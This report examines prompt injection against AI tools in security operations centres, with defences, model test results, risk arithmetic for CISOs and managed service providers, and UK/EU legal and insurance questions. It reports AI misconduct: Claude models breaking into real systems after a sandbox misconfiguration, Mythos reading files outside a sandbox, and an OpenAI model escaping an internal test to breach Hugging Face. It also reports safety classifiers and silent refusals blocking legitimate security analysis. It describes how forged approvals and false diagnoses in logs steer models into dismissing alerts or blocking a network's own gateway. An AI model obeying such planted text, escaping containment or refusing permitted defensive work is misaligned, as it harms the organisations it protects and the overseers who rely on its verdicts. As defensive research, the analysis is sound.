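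Anthropic's article on containing Claude argues that companies lose more by not using agents as agents become able to do the work of a whole team, so companies should deploy them and limit the damage they can do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound where the damage can be limited. AI Now's advice makes most sense where it can't be, such as in a control room where an agent is useless without access to the equipment. To justify a broader retreat from AI in cyber defence, AI Now would have to show that organisations with well-isolated agents suffer more harm than similar organisations without them, and neither side has measured this.

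## Which technical defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

The most effective defences keep the attacker's words out of the model's input, or use ordinary software to check the model's proposed actions. In small tests, one defence of each kind stopped every attack. Better models also help, but some attacks still succeed against them in their developers' own tests. The safety rules on the newest models can also block legitimate security work.

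Prompt injection has no complete fix, and David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that there may never be one. Pasquini and colleagues call it an open problem in general, but they think a narrow task can have a much stronger defence, and they built one for IT operations.

### Masking what outsiders wrote

Their defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text that outsiders can write with neutral labels before an agent reads it. It does not try to judge whether the text is malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making the text more convincing. The defender sets it up before the agent starts work:

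1. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input, such as login forms. The defender adds any that it missed.
2. Another program sends a unique marker to each of these places in requests that are likely to cause errors.
3. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. An outsider can write to any field where it turns up.
4. A language model writes a template for each affected kind of record, separating the outsider's text from the rest. Software tests the template on records with random characters in place of the marker and asks the model to try again if it fails.

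When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the outsider's text. A username that contains a false diagnosis might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused forty errors. The original record stays in storage for people to read.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the researchers repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90% of the time, none worked. Simple measures such as marking fields as untrusted or requiring a fixed answer format only about halved the success rate of Pandey and Bhujang's best attacks.

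### What masking costs and how it can fail

Masking removes information, so it could make the agent worse at its job. To check this, Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks involving genuine faults and ran each task three times with no attacker present. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a modest loss.

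The perfect score against attacks calls for more caution, because the researchers reran their existing attacks and did not have an attacker search for gaps in the templates. A gap could be a field that the setup missed, or a record with too little structure for a template to capture. Defenders have a better chance of finding these gaps first, because they can read the application's source code and outsiders usually can't. But a software update can add a new kind of log message, so somebody has to repeat the setup after updates.

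AIOpsShield also does nothing about text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool that someone has installed for it.

### Why masking suits telemetry better than malware or email

An engineer looking for the cause of an outage needs the time, the error code and the part of the system that failed, all of which the defender's own software generates. The text a stranger typed into a username field is seldom useful.

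A SOC more often needs to read text written by outsiders. If AIOpsShield replaced the web address in the retailer's firewall log with "URL#7", the model would no longer receive the SQL injection attempt. It would still receive the fields the firewall wrote, which record that the request was blocked and which attack pattern it matched. That may be enough for many routine alerts, but not when the firewall has let a new kind of attack through and the only sign of it is in the address. Pasquini and colleagues tested the agent's usefulness on faults such as a wrongly configured port, so they did not measure how much usefulness a SOC would lose.

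Attackers write almost everything in malware and phishing emails, so masking would leave the model little to judge. A SOC can still mask telemetry, but it has to rely on other defences when a model reads files and emails.

### Detectors that look for planted text

A detector is a separate model that scans text for prompt injection before the main model reads it. Detectors are attractive because companies can add one without changing anything else. Pasquini and colleagues tested three: Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, and DataSentinel, which academic researchers developed and trained against a simulated attacker that adapts. Each scanned the telemetry and other system output line by line.

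PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis, and DataSentinel caught only 15%, probably because a false diagnosis doesn't look like an order.

None of the three detectors flagged any clean text, so a detector can still be worth running. An alarm is a strong sign that someone is trying to manipulate the tool, and a detector may well catch blunt text such as FRUITSHELL's comment. But a SOC should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the text is safe. These were 2025 detectors, and newer ones may do better.

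### How well do current models resist?

Many developers train models to resist planted text and also add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. They publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's August 2026 update. When an automated attacker gave GPT-5.6 Sol hostile instructions directly, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded. For instructions hidden in emails, files or other material, which is the relevant case for a SOC, average success rates were 2.94% to 3.77% across the three versions of GPT-5.6.

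Anthropic's results vary even more with the task. Digital Applied (2026) cites the company's June system card for figures on coding agents, and VentureBeat reported an earlier test of a web-browsing agent.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden instructions, average of OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacker adapts | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | 2.09% |
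| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |

Opus 4.8's rate ranges from 0.5% to 31.5%, so a low rate in one use does not guarantee a low rate in another. The two browser results also suggest that the safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. A company that runs a model without its developer's safeguards should not expect the lower figure.

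Repeated attempts raise the risk of a successful attack. In February, VentureBeat reported tests in which Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the attack evidently works quickly in some situations but fails in others however often it is repeated.

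All of these tests measure whether hidden text gets a model to do something harmful, not whether a false cover story gets it to close an alert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the company's best result yet on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but also that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The second finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not a test of planted text. It is still a warning for SOCs, because forged approvals were among the most effective texts in the log experiments.

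### When safety rules block the analyst

An analyst who asks a model to decode a hidden script or explain how the script steals passwords may get a refusal, a vague answer or a reply from a weaker model, because a criminal might ask the same thing.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) explained that Fable 5's safeguards would hand queries on some subjects to Opus 4.8. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate is likely to be much higher in a SOC, because nearly all its questions are about attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic says this is a deliberate safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

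A model can become better at resisting planted text without becoming more willing to do security work. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused more requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity. Changing supplier may not solve the problem, because OpenAI explained before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it also combines trained refusals with classifiers to prevent misuse.

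Silent refusals are especially awkward for triage because an empty response gives an analyst no warning that someone has planted text. In attack tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, although the two models had nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained what looked suspicious, which would alert an analyst to the planted text. The 61% comes from deliberate attacks, so ordinary evidence should produce fewer empty responses.

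Organisations doing defensive security work can apply for a less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A company that mainly wants to check its own source code may not need to apply, because Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, ran on Mythos 5.1 in September and was open to all Claude Enterprise customers.

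Access to Mythos should reduce refusals on genuine malware, but it is not a general defence against planted text. Mythos and Fable are the same model, so Mythos is unlikely to be better at spotting a forged approval. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards one field at a time, so permission for security work probably would not stop the model from refusing GuardBreaker's question about nuclear weapons. A SOC can avoid an outside company's classifiers by running an open model on its own hardware, but some open models did very badly in Nakajima's tests.

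### Checking where an action's details came from

Attackers will sometimes mislead even a good model, so a SOC also needs defences that control what happens afterwards. Nguyen tested one such defence against "actuator hijacking", Nguyen's term for attacks in which text in a log makes an AI-run SOC take a harmful action. An actuator is the part of a system that carries out decisions, such as the software that changes a firewall's rules.

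The attacker in this study has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity that a monitored computer will log. Nguyen divides the possible attacks into five categories:

- hiding a detection
- turning the SOC's enforcement against its own organisation
- exploiting the number of systems that one action can affect
- corrupting the record of an incident
- making content from one context leak into another

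The test used a real detection-and-response system in which a language model read the logs and its decisions went to the firewall without human approval. Nguyen ran eight automated scenarios from four of the categories. Without defences, the attacker hijacked the system in three of the eight. In one, the system blocked the network's own gateway, which connects it to other networks.

Nguyen's defence, provenance-bound actuator gating, requires each detail of an action, such as which address to block, to come from a field that software has extracted from the log and marked as trusted. This rules out details taken from the model's free-text reasoning, which the attacker's words may have influenced.

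In the retailer's case, suppose the stranger's browser identifier falsely names the gateway's address as the source of the attack, and the model requests a block on that address. The gate checks the trusted fields and rejects the request, because the address appears only in the browser identifier. It would allow a block on the stranger's own address, because the firewall recorded that address from the connection itself.

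With the full defence, the attacker hijacked none of the eight scenarios. Nguyen warns that this is a case study of one model in one deployment. Eight scenarios are also too few to establish a low failure rate, since zero out of eight is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 30%. The design is a better reason for confidence because, if the gate works correctly, an address that appears only in the attacker's text cannot reach the firewall, however persuasive the text is.

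The gate depends on software extracting the fields correctly. The login-protection tools of 2007 failed at this step because they mistook an address somebody had typed for the address of the connection. A trusted address can also be the wrong one to block, for example if the attacker shares it with hundreds of customers on a mobile network. The gate also limits only actions, so it does not stop an attacker who persuades the model to do nothing.

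The rule can also hold up useful actions that depend on details only the attacker wrote. For example, a SOC may want to protect employees from a phishing email by blocking the website it links to, but the link is in the body of the email. A strict gate would prevent the block until a person approved it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to relax the rule. Its system tracks the origin of each detail and normally rejects anything untrusted or unknown, but a policy can allow one type of untrusted data in one specific field. A SOC could allow links from reported emails only in the "website to block" field. It would then need a list of websites that the tool must never block, because an attacker could put a supplier's web address in a phishing email.

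### Other fixed checks on actions

Some designs let the model choose only from a short list of actions. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can ask to block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. Software, rather than the model, checks that each detail has the right form and builds the command from a template, which stops an attacker from smuggling extra commands into an address. This design would not by itself have prevented the outage in Nguyen's test, because the gateway's address has the right form.

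Checking the consequences of planned actions might have prevented it. Addington, of California State University Long Beach, proposes Agent-Lock, which compares planned actions with the organisation's records of its equipment, user permissions and approved changes. It also enforces rules over a whole sequence of actions, such as keeping the main telemetry and login systems reachable. Such a rule can stop a harmful block even if no one knows what led to it. But Agent-Lock relies on accurate records, and many organisations' equipment lists are out of date.

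Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. The defence in *AGATE* (2026) therefore links repeated requests in a ledger and saves the evidence behind each decision. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes an agent with a gate that can also turn a risky action into a dry run or send it to a person. The test used a simulator and a stand-in for the language model, so it is evidence about the gate's behaviour, not about how well a real agent would perform behind it.

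The gate should be ordinary code with fixed rules, because no wording can override a fixed rule that protects the gateway. A second language model that judges whether an action looks dangerous is useful for cases the rules do not cover. In Anthropic's test, the approving model in Claude Code caught most dangerous commands, but Friendly Fire got past such a model. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that the second model has the same weakness as the first, which slightly overstates the problem.

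### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

CaMeL, a research design that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines, uses a privileged model that receives the user's request and writes the plan. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can return only data in a strict format. Every piece of data has a label recording its origin, and software checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

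A SOC could have the quarantined model read the firewall log and return only an address, an attack type from a fixed list and a count, so that the acting model would never receive text written by an outsider. This separation was missing when Sentry's agent passed the attacker's suggested fix to a coding agent as free text.

Planted text can still cause the quarantined model to choose "harmless" from the list, which gives the acting model a false verdict in the correct format. Separation stops the attacker from dictating new actions, but the acting model may still take the wrong permitted action because it relies on that verdict.

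CaMeL also slows the system down and needs more policies as the organisation adds tools. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that defences of this type suit incident response, because an investigator often cannot plan the next step before reading the evidence. This is a serious objection to using CaMeL for a whole investigation, but it matters less for the response at the end, when the possible actions are few and the SOC can write a policy for each one.

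### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that reviews firewall logs needs to read them and perhaps to block an address for an hour, but not to control the company's domain settings. If the agent had lacked that control, the Ghostjacking attack that redirected a company's email would have failed every time, whatever commands the agent issued. This follows from how permissions work and needs no experiment to establish, but it holds only while the permissions stay narrow.

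A book chapter from Manning adds that an agent should have the permissions of the person using it, not those of a powerful shared account, and that limiting how often it can act helps contain damage. Cisco recommends barriers outside the agent as well, including dividing the network so that an intruder cannot move freely and allowing only approved programs to run. Restricting permissions slows work when the agent lacks one it legitimately needs, which will tempt administrators to grant more than necessary.

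A sandbox protects a SOC only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. No attacker had planted text in these cases, but the same mistake in a SOC's sandbox would let hostile code out just as easily. Before using a sandbox, a SOC should try to reach the internet and the company's network from inside it.

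A correctly configured sandbox can still have flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use one to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

### Requiring agreement with conventional detection

Most of these controls on actions do little when the AI tool wrongly judges something malicious to be safe. The best protection against that is to stop the tool from clearing anything on its own. For example, a mail filter could deliver an attachment only if both the model and conventional detection find nothing wrong. A SOC could prevent the model from closing an alert when a reliable rule has identified a known attack.

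Suppose planted text gets the model to clear 35% of malicious files, the success rate of the best techniques in Talos's tests. Suppose also that conventional detection misses 39%, the share of Arctic Wolf's samples that evaded every signature-based antivirus product. If the two failures were unrelated, about 14% of malicious files would get past both defences. But the figures come from different collections of malware, and a capable attacker will test a file against both kinds of defence, so combining them could reduce the risk by much less than this estimate suggests.

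Combining detectors with different weaknesses helps. *NLLog* (2026) describes a lightweight detector that flags log events whose frequency or mix departs from normal. Text claiming that a technical team approved the activity would not make a burst of logins look more normal to such a detector. However, it can miss an attack made up of individually ordinary events in an unusual order, so its developers intend it to run alongside detectors that examine sequences.

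Requiring agreement creates more work for people, because a false alarm from either side keeps a case open. That reduces the time savings the organisation bought the AI tool for. A sensible compromise is to require agreement where a missed attack would do the most harm, such as on servers that control employees' accounts, and let the model close low-risk alerts on its own.

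## How large is the risk for a CISO, and for a provider serving many clients?

On present evidence, planted text poses a small risk, and a SOC is much more likely to miss an attack for ordinary reasons. Researchers know of few attackers who use it, and misleading an AI tool about one alert seldom hides a whole intrusion. The risk is greater for an MSP, because text that fools its tool once may work on many clients in the same week. A chief information security officer (CISO) can estimate the risk roughly, but one of the numbers in the estimate is a guess.

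### What could an organisation lose?

| Loss | How planted text could cause it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intrusion | The tool labels an attack harmless or leaves it out of a summary, and nobody looks again | Laboratory tests only |
| Delayed containment | The tool refuses, stops early or sends analysts to the wrong computer | Real malware contains text meant to stop analysis, but there is no known case of a delay |
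| Self-inflicted outage | The tool blocks or disconnects something the organisation needs | Laboratory tests only, including one in which a system blocked its own network's gateway |
| Leaked data or credentials | An agent runs the attacker's command or sends data out | Laboratory tests, and researchers' trials on real organisations' agents |
| Corrupted case record | False details enter a summary, and later decisions rely on them | Laboratory tests only |

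No confirmed attack has caused any of these losses by planting text for a defender's AI tool to read. Leaks have come closest to happening this way, because more than 100 agents at real organisations acted on Tenet's false error reports.

Cynet's *When the Agent Becomes the Attacker* (2026) describes a similar trial. Some companies publish text files that help AI agents use their websites. Researchers found 120 references in these files to code packages or web domains that the companies had never registered. They registered some of the names themselves and uploaded test packages. Within an hour, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had installed one, and dozens of other installations followed over the next few weeks. These were coding agents, not SOC tools, but a criminal who did the same could have run code inside the companies that installed the packages.

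The harm from a delay depends on what the attacker does in that time. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a misleading summary can delay containment even if the model that wrote it has no power to act, though they did not measure any delays. According to Cynet, the intruder that breached Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI model that had escaped from an internal test, and it carried out more than 17,000 actions in a single weekend. At that average rate, an hour's delay would have allowed roughly 350 more.

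A corrupted case record is probably the easiest of these losses to underestimate. If a summary names the wrong computer, the organisation may clean that one and leave the attacker on another. It may then warn the wrong customers and give its regulator a false account. If the record wrongly calls an attack harmless, a tool that consults earlier cases could also use that verdict as a precedent.

### How many attacks would a SOC miss?

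A simple formula gives the number of malicious alerts that a SOC would miss because of planted text:

Expected misses = malicious alerts × share with planted text × suppression rate × share not caught by another control

Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a year about real malicious activity, 5% of them contain planted text, and that text makes the model label the alert harmless 15% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang's test found that rate for forged approvals when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted. The company would miss 1,000 × 5% × 15% = 7.5 of these alerts a year. If a second control, such as a conventional detection rule that the model cannot overrule, caught 80% of those, the company would miss 1.5 a year.

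The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Share with planted text | Suppression rate | Caught by another control | Misses per 1,000 malicious alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 15% | None | 7.5 |
| With a second control | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1.5 |
| No defence in the prompt | 5% | 68% | None | 34 |
| Planted text is rare | 0.1% | 15% | None | 0.15 |
| Planted text is common | 50% | 15% | 80% | 15 |

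The share of alerts with planted text matters most, and nobody has measured it. The 5% figure is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. If the true share today is nearer 0.1%, a company with 1,000 malicious alerts a year would miss one because of planted text every six or seven years. The share could also rise quickly, because attackers can add a sentence to an attack with almost no effort.

Pandey and Bhujang measured the 15% in a narrow test that did not include attackers who try again. Sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 8% and 22%, which would mean 4 to 11 misses in the starting example. Gemini 4's 17% in Canale's small test suggests that 15% is plausible for a current model, though the close agreement is partly luck.

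For these reasons the estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. It is still useful for comparing controls, because a second control that catches 80% of the misses has the same proportional effect whatever the other numbers are. A CISO can also use it to estimate costs. If one missed alert in 50 led to a breach costing £2 million, the 7.5 misses would cost £300,000 a year on average, and the second control would save £240,000 of that. The one-in-50 rate and the £2 million cost are also invented, and a CISO should replace them with the organisation's own figures.

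### Is that a lot?

AI tools also close alerts wrongly when there is no planted text. At Gemini 4's error rate in Canale's study (21 out of 59), a company with 1,000 malicious alerts would wrongly close about 350 of them, compared with 7.5 because of planted text. The tools in a well-run SOC may do much better, but ordinary mistakes are likely to be a bigger problem than planted text for some time.

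People miss alerts too. In Dropzone's survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated. Analysts presumably pick the most serious ones first, so the share of real attacks that go unread should be lower, but it could easily exceed the 0.75% in the starting example. A company that switched off its AI tool to avoid planted text might therefore miss more attacks.

Planted text helps the attacker who wrote it, whereas ordinary mistakes fall on attacks more or less at random. A capable attacker who has practised on the same product could succeed much more often than the average suggests, and is likely to do more damage than most. A CISO at a bank or a defence supplier should give this more weight than one at a small retailer.

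### What if the attacker keeps trying?

An attacker can send many versions of the same request. If each has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A second control that catches 80% of the successes lowers the chance to 3% for each attempt and about 26% for at least one success in ten.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that recognises one forged approval will probably recognise a similar one. In Canale's test, the cheaper Flash-Lite closed 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have closed 86%. Gemini 4's rate stayed at 17% after four attempts, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to about 52%. The 80% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

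Retrying also leaves evidence. Ten attempts at a 15% success rate leave an average of eight or nine correctly labelled alerts, any of which could lead an analyst to the attacker. This helps the defender only if somebody connects the alerts. The attempts may look unrelated if each comes from a different address, and a busy SOC seldom investigates probes that the firewall blocked.

Fooling the tool once may not be enough to hide an intrusion, either. Suppose an intrusion sets off three alerts, all containing planted text. If the tool's errors on them were independent, it would label all three harmless in only about one in 300 intrusions. If the same forged approval either fools the model every time or never does, that would happen in 15% of intrusions. There may also be an alert that the attacker cannot influence, as in Canale's fuller test, unless the tool reads it alongside the others.

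### What changes for a provider with many clients?

An MSP may use the same model, prompt and permissions for all its clients. This changes the pattern of losses more than it changes the average loss.

Suppose an attacker sends the websites of 40 clients the same planted text, which has a 15% chance of working. If each client had a separate tool that failed independently, about six clients would miss the attack, and at least one almost certainly would. If all 40 share a tool that responds identically every time, there is an 85% chance that none of them miss it and a 15% chance that they all do. The average is six in both cases, but an MSP with enough staff to handle six break-ins at once may be unable to handle 40, with every client asking for help on the same day.

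The real risk lies somewhere between these extremes. The same model can give different answers to the same text, and clients' logs and settings differ. A shared tool still clearly helps the attacker, because text that worked on one client is worth trying on all the others. An attacker might even become a client, perhaps through a free trial, to learn how the tool responds.

Sharing also helps the defender. If an analyst finds planted text in one client's logs, the MSP can search for it in the other clients' logs and correct the prompt once for all of them. A small company running its own tool would probably never hear about the text. For many such companies, a competent MSP is safer than doing the work alone, even with the risk of a shared failure.

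Putting several clients' data in one prompt creates a separate danger. An MSP might do this when it asks its tool to summarize the night's alerts across all clients. Text that an attacker planted in one client's logs could then affect the model's assessment of another client. If the tool can also act, the text might lead it to change the second client's settings or put one client's data in another's report. Using a separate prompt and credentials for each client prevents most of this, but it costs more and makes it harder to spot an attack that hits several clients.

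A client usually receives the alerts that the MSP escalates and perhaps a monthly report, but does not see the prompt, the model's version or the alerts the tool closed. When the MSP escalates few alerts in a month, the client cannot tell whether nothing happened or the tool dismissed something it should not have.

The evidence specific to MSPs is thin. None of the experiments on planted text tested one AI tool serving several clients, so nobody knows how often the same text would fool it for all of them. There is also little information on how MSPs build their tools. Cynet's article raises the concern that MSPs are connecting agents to several models and cloud services without central oversight, but it gives no figures. This is an informed opinion, but Cynet has a commercial interest because it sells security software to MSPs.

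### What Kaseya showed about shared tools

There is much better evidence that harm can spread through an MSP's tools in general. The best-known case began on 2 July 2021, when criminals using the REvil ransomware attacked VSA, a program from the American software company Kaseya that MSPs used to manage their clients' computers remotely. The criminals exploited flaws in internet-facing VSA servers that MSPs ran themselves, then used VSA to send clients' computers the ransomware disguised as a software update.

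Kaseya said the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers, many of them MSPs, but up to 1,500 businesses further down the chain, or about 25 for each direct customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop was not a Kaseya customer, but its till software supplier used Kaseya's VSA. Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because its tills stopped working.

The clients' computers ran the ransomware because it came through a trusted tool. VSA needed broad permissions to work, and Kaseya had advised customers to exempt some of its folders from antivirus scanning. An MSP's AI agent could create a similar risk if it has administrator rights on every client's systems and the clients' other defences treat its actions as routine.

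The Kaseya attack is good evidence of how far damage can spread from a shared tool, but it doesn't show how likely planted text is to cause such damage. The REvil group took control of the VSA servers and could run any code, whereas planted text works only some of the time and can trigger only actions the agent is able to take. VSA also delivered the ransomware to everyone, while an attacker using planted text normally has to get it into each client's logs. That is easy with public websites, but it still takes some effort and leaves traces.

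Other attacks besides Kaseya have reached clients through their MSPs. The UK government's policy paper *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) cites Operation Cloud Hopper, in which attackers broke into several MSPs and reached the data of clients around the world. It also describes a May 2024 attack that reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through an MSP and put the personal data of about 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk.

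### Who answers for a missed attack?

A client that hires an MSP is usually held responsible for a breach before the MSP is, because the client remains responsible to its own customers and regulators. It cannot pass that responsibility to software. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises guidance that a human remains accountable for what an AI agent does. A CISO therefore cannot shift the blame for a breach by saying that the AI tool closed the alert.

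How much the client can recover from the MSP depends on their contract. Many contracts promise a response within a certain time but don't guarantee that the MSP will detect every attack, and many cap the MSP's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the retailer pays £60,000 a year and loses £2 million in a breach that the MSP's tool dismissed. With such a cap, the retailer would normally recover at most £60,000.

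A client may also struggle to prove fault, because only the MSP would have the prompt, the model's version and the record of what the model read, and it may not have kept them. But an MSP will find it harder to argue that planted text was unforeseeable now that several security companies have published real examples.

In the European Union, the NIS2 directive already covers most medium and large MSPs, including those that provide security services. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks and to consider the security of their own suppliers, which should include the company behind an AI model. Under Article 23, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Article 20 requires senior management to approve and oversee the security measures,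 and allows managers to be held liable if the company breaks the rules. National authorities can fine the largest providers, with the maximum fine set at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive does not mention planted text, so regulators would have to apply its general duties. The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If an AI tool dismissed the evidence of an attack and no person saw it, the deadline would probably start when someone discovered the mistake, perhaps months later. A regulator might still ask whether a careful company would have noticed sooner.

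### What is changing in UK law?

The UK does not yet specifically regulate the security of managed services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that, but it is not law as of 5 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Shelby calls the bill the most significant reform of UK cyber security law in nearly a decade in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026).

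The Bill would cover medium and large MSPs that serve UK customers, even if they are based abroad. The government's policy paper specifically includes companies that run a SOC or a SIEM for their clients. The government's earlier proposals would have covered about 1,000 additional technology providers, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech suppliers and data centres to face UK cyber law duties*. Small MSPs would be exempt unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers, so many small businesses would still have only their contract to rely on.

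Three of the proposed duties matter most here:

- **Security measures.** An MSP would have to take proportionate measures to protect the systems its service relies on. It would have to consider the state of the art, which *Relevant managed service providers* says could include the techniques attackers may use. Planted text is now a publicly known technique, so an MSP that never considered it could be in a weak position.
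- **Reporting.** An MSP would have to notify the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive the notifications too. This would include some incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service, as a quiet intrusion often does.
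- **Telling customers.** After the full report, an MSP would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them and keep them informed. That will be difficult for an MSP whose AI tool has mixed several clients' data or written false details into the case record.

It is unclear whether every attack that an MSP's tool missed would count as the MSP's own incident. The duties concern the systems behind the managed service, and an intrusion into a client's network may not affect those systems. But if planted text corrupted the verdicts of the MSP's AI tool, one could reasonably argue that the MSP's own system was affected. The answer may depend on the thresholds for a significant incident, which the government has left to later regulations.

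According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), some parts of the Bill will take effect within two months of its becoming law, but the details on security measures and reporting must wait for a consultation and secondary legislation. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the main duties to apply from around 2028. UK data protection law already requires an organisation to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and an MSP handling personal data for a client must tell the client of a breach without undue delay.

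The government has also started to address AI in the Bill. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the Bill that would help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Peers have separately debated whether executives should be personally liable under the Bill, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

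### Would insurance pay?

A cyber policy normally covers the costs of an intrusion, whether a person or an AI tool missed it, but this depends on the policy's wording. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to some of its policies to make clear that they cover security failures caused by AI. Since January 2026, however, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies.

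General liability policies rarely pay for cyber attacks, so those exclusions may make little difference to a CISO. The bigger concern for an MSP is its professional liability policy, which pays when a client sues over poor service. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in policies of this type. An MSP with such an exclusion could be uninsured against a claim that its AI tool dismissed an attack, and might then be unable to pay a client that won in court.

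No publicly known insurance claim involves an attack hidden with the help of planted text, so it is uncertain how an insurer would treat one. This is especially so if the customer had said in its application that analysts review every alert when a model closes most of them.

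## What should an organisation settle before it relies on AI triage?

Before an organisation relies on an AI triage tool, it should decide what the tool may read and change, which of its verdicts need a second check, and which test results would rule out using it. The most important rule is that the tool may raise an alert's priority on its own but needs a second check before it closes a serious alert. Human approval adds little protection unless the reviewer sees the original evidence and has time to read it.

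### What does each tool read, and what can it do?

The security team should start with a list of every AI tool that reads security evidence, including any general chatbot that analysts paste logs into. At the retailer, a good inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Hostile content it reads | What it produces | What it may do alone | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox triage | Text, links and attachments in reported emails | A label for each email | Raise priority, quarantine the reported email | Its own account, with access to reported emails only |
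| Log summaries | Web addresses, browser identifiers, attempted usernames | A summary for an analyst | Nothing | Its own read-only SIEM account |
| Malware analysis | Strings, comments, file names, output from running the file | A verdict and a report | Run the file in a sandbox | None that work outside the sandbox |
| Automated response | Alerts, and whatever the other three tools write | A proposed action | Block an outside address for an hour, isolate an ordinary laptop | Its own account, with permission for those two actions only |

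These are settings to aim for. A first inventory may turn up worse ones, such as a log summariser that runs under an administrator's account.

The row for automated response is the easiest to get wrong, because the response tool reads what the mailbox tool wrote about an email without opening the email itself. The team therefore has to trace where each tool's output goes.

Some inputs are easy to overlook. Jeff Brown's list for IANS includes support tickets, fraud alerts and vendor bulletins as well as firewall logs. An organisation can check which fields reach a model by sending harmless markers through its own website, as in AIOpsShield's setup.

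David C recommends a rule for permissions that comes from an online discussion between two developers. When a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. The mailbox tool would then have no more power than a stranger who sends an email, and the response tool could do nothing. That is too strict for a tool meant to act at night, but it is a good default because the team must justify each exception. In guidance published in May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, advises CISOs to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Blocking an outside address for an hour meets that standard, but changing the company's domain settings does not.

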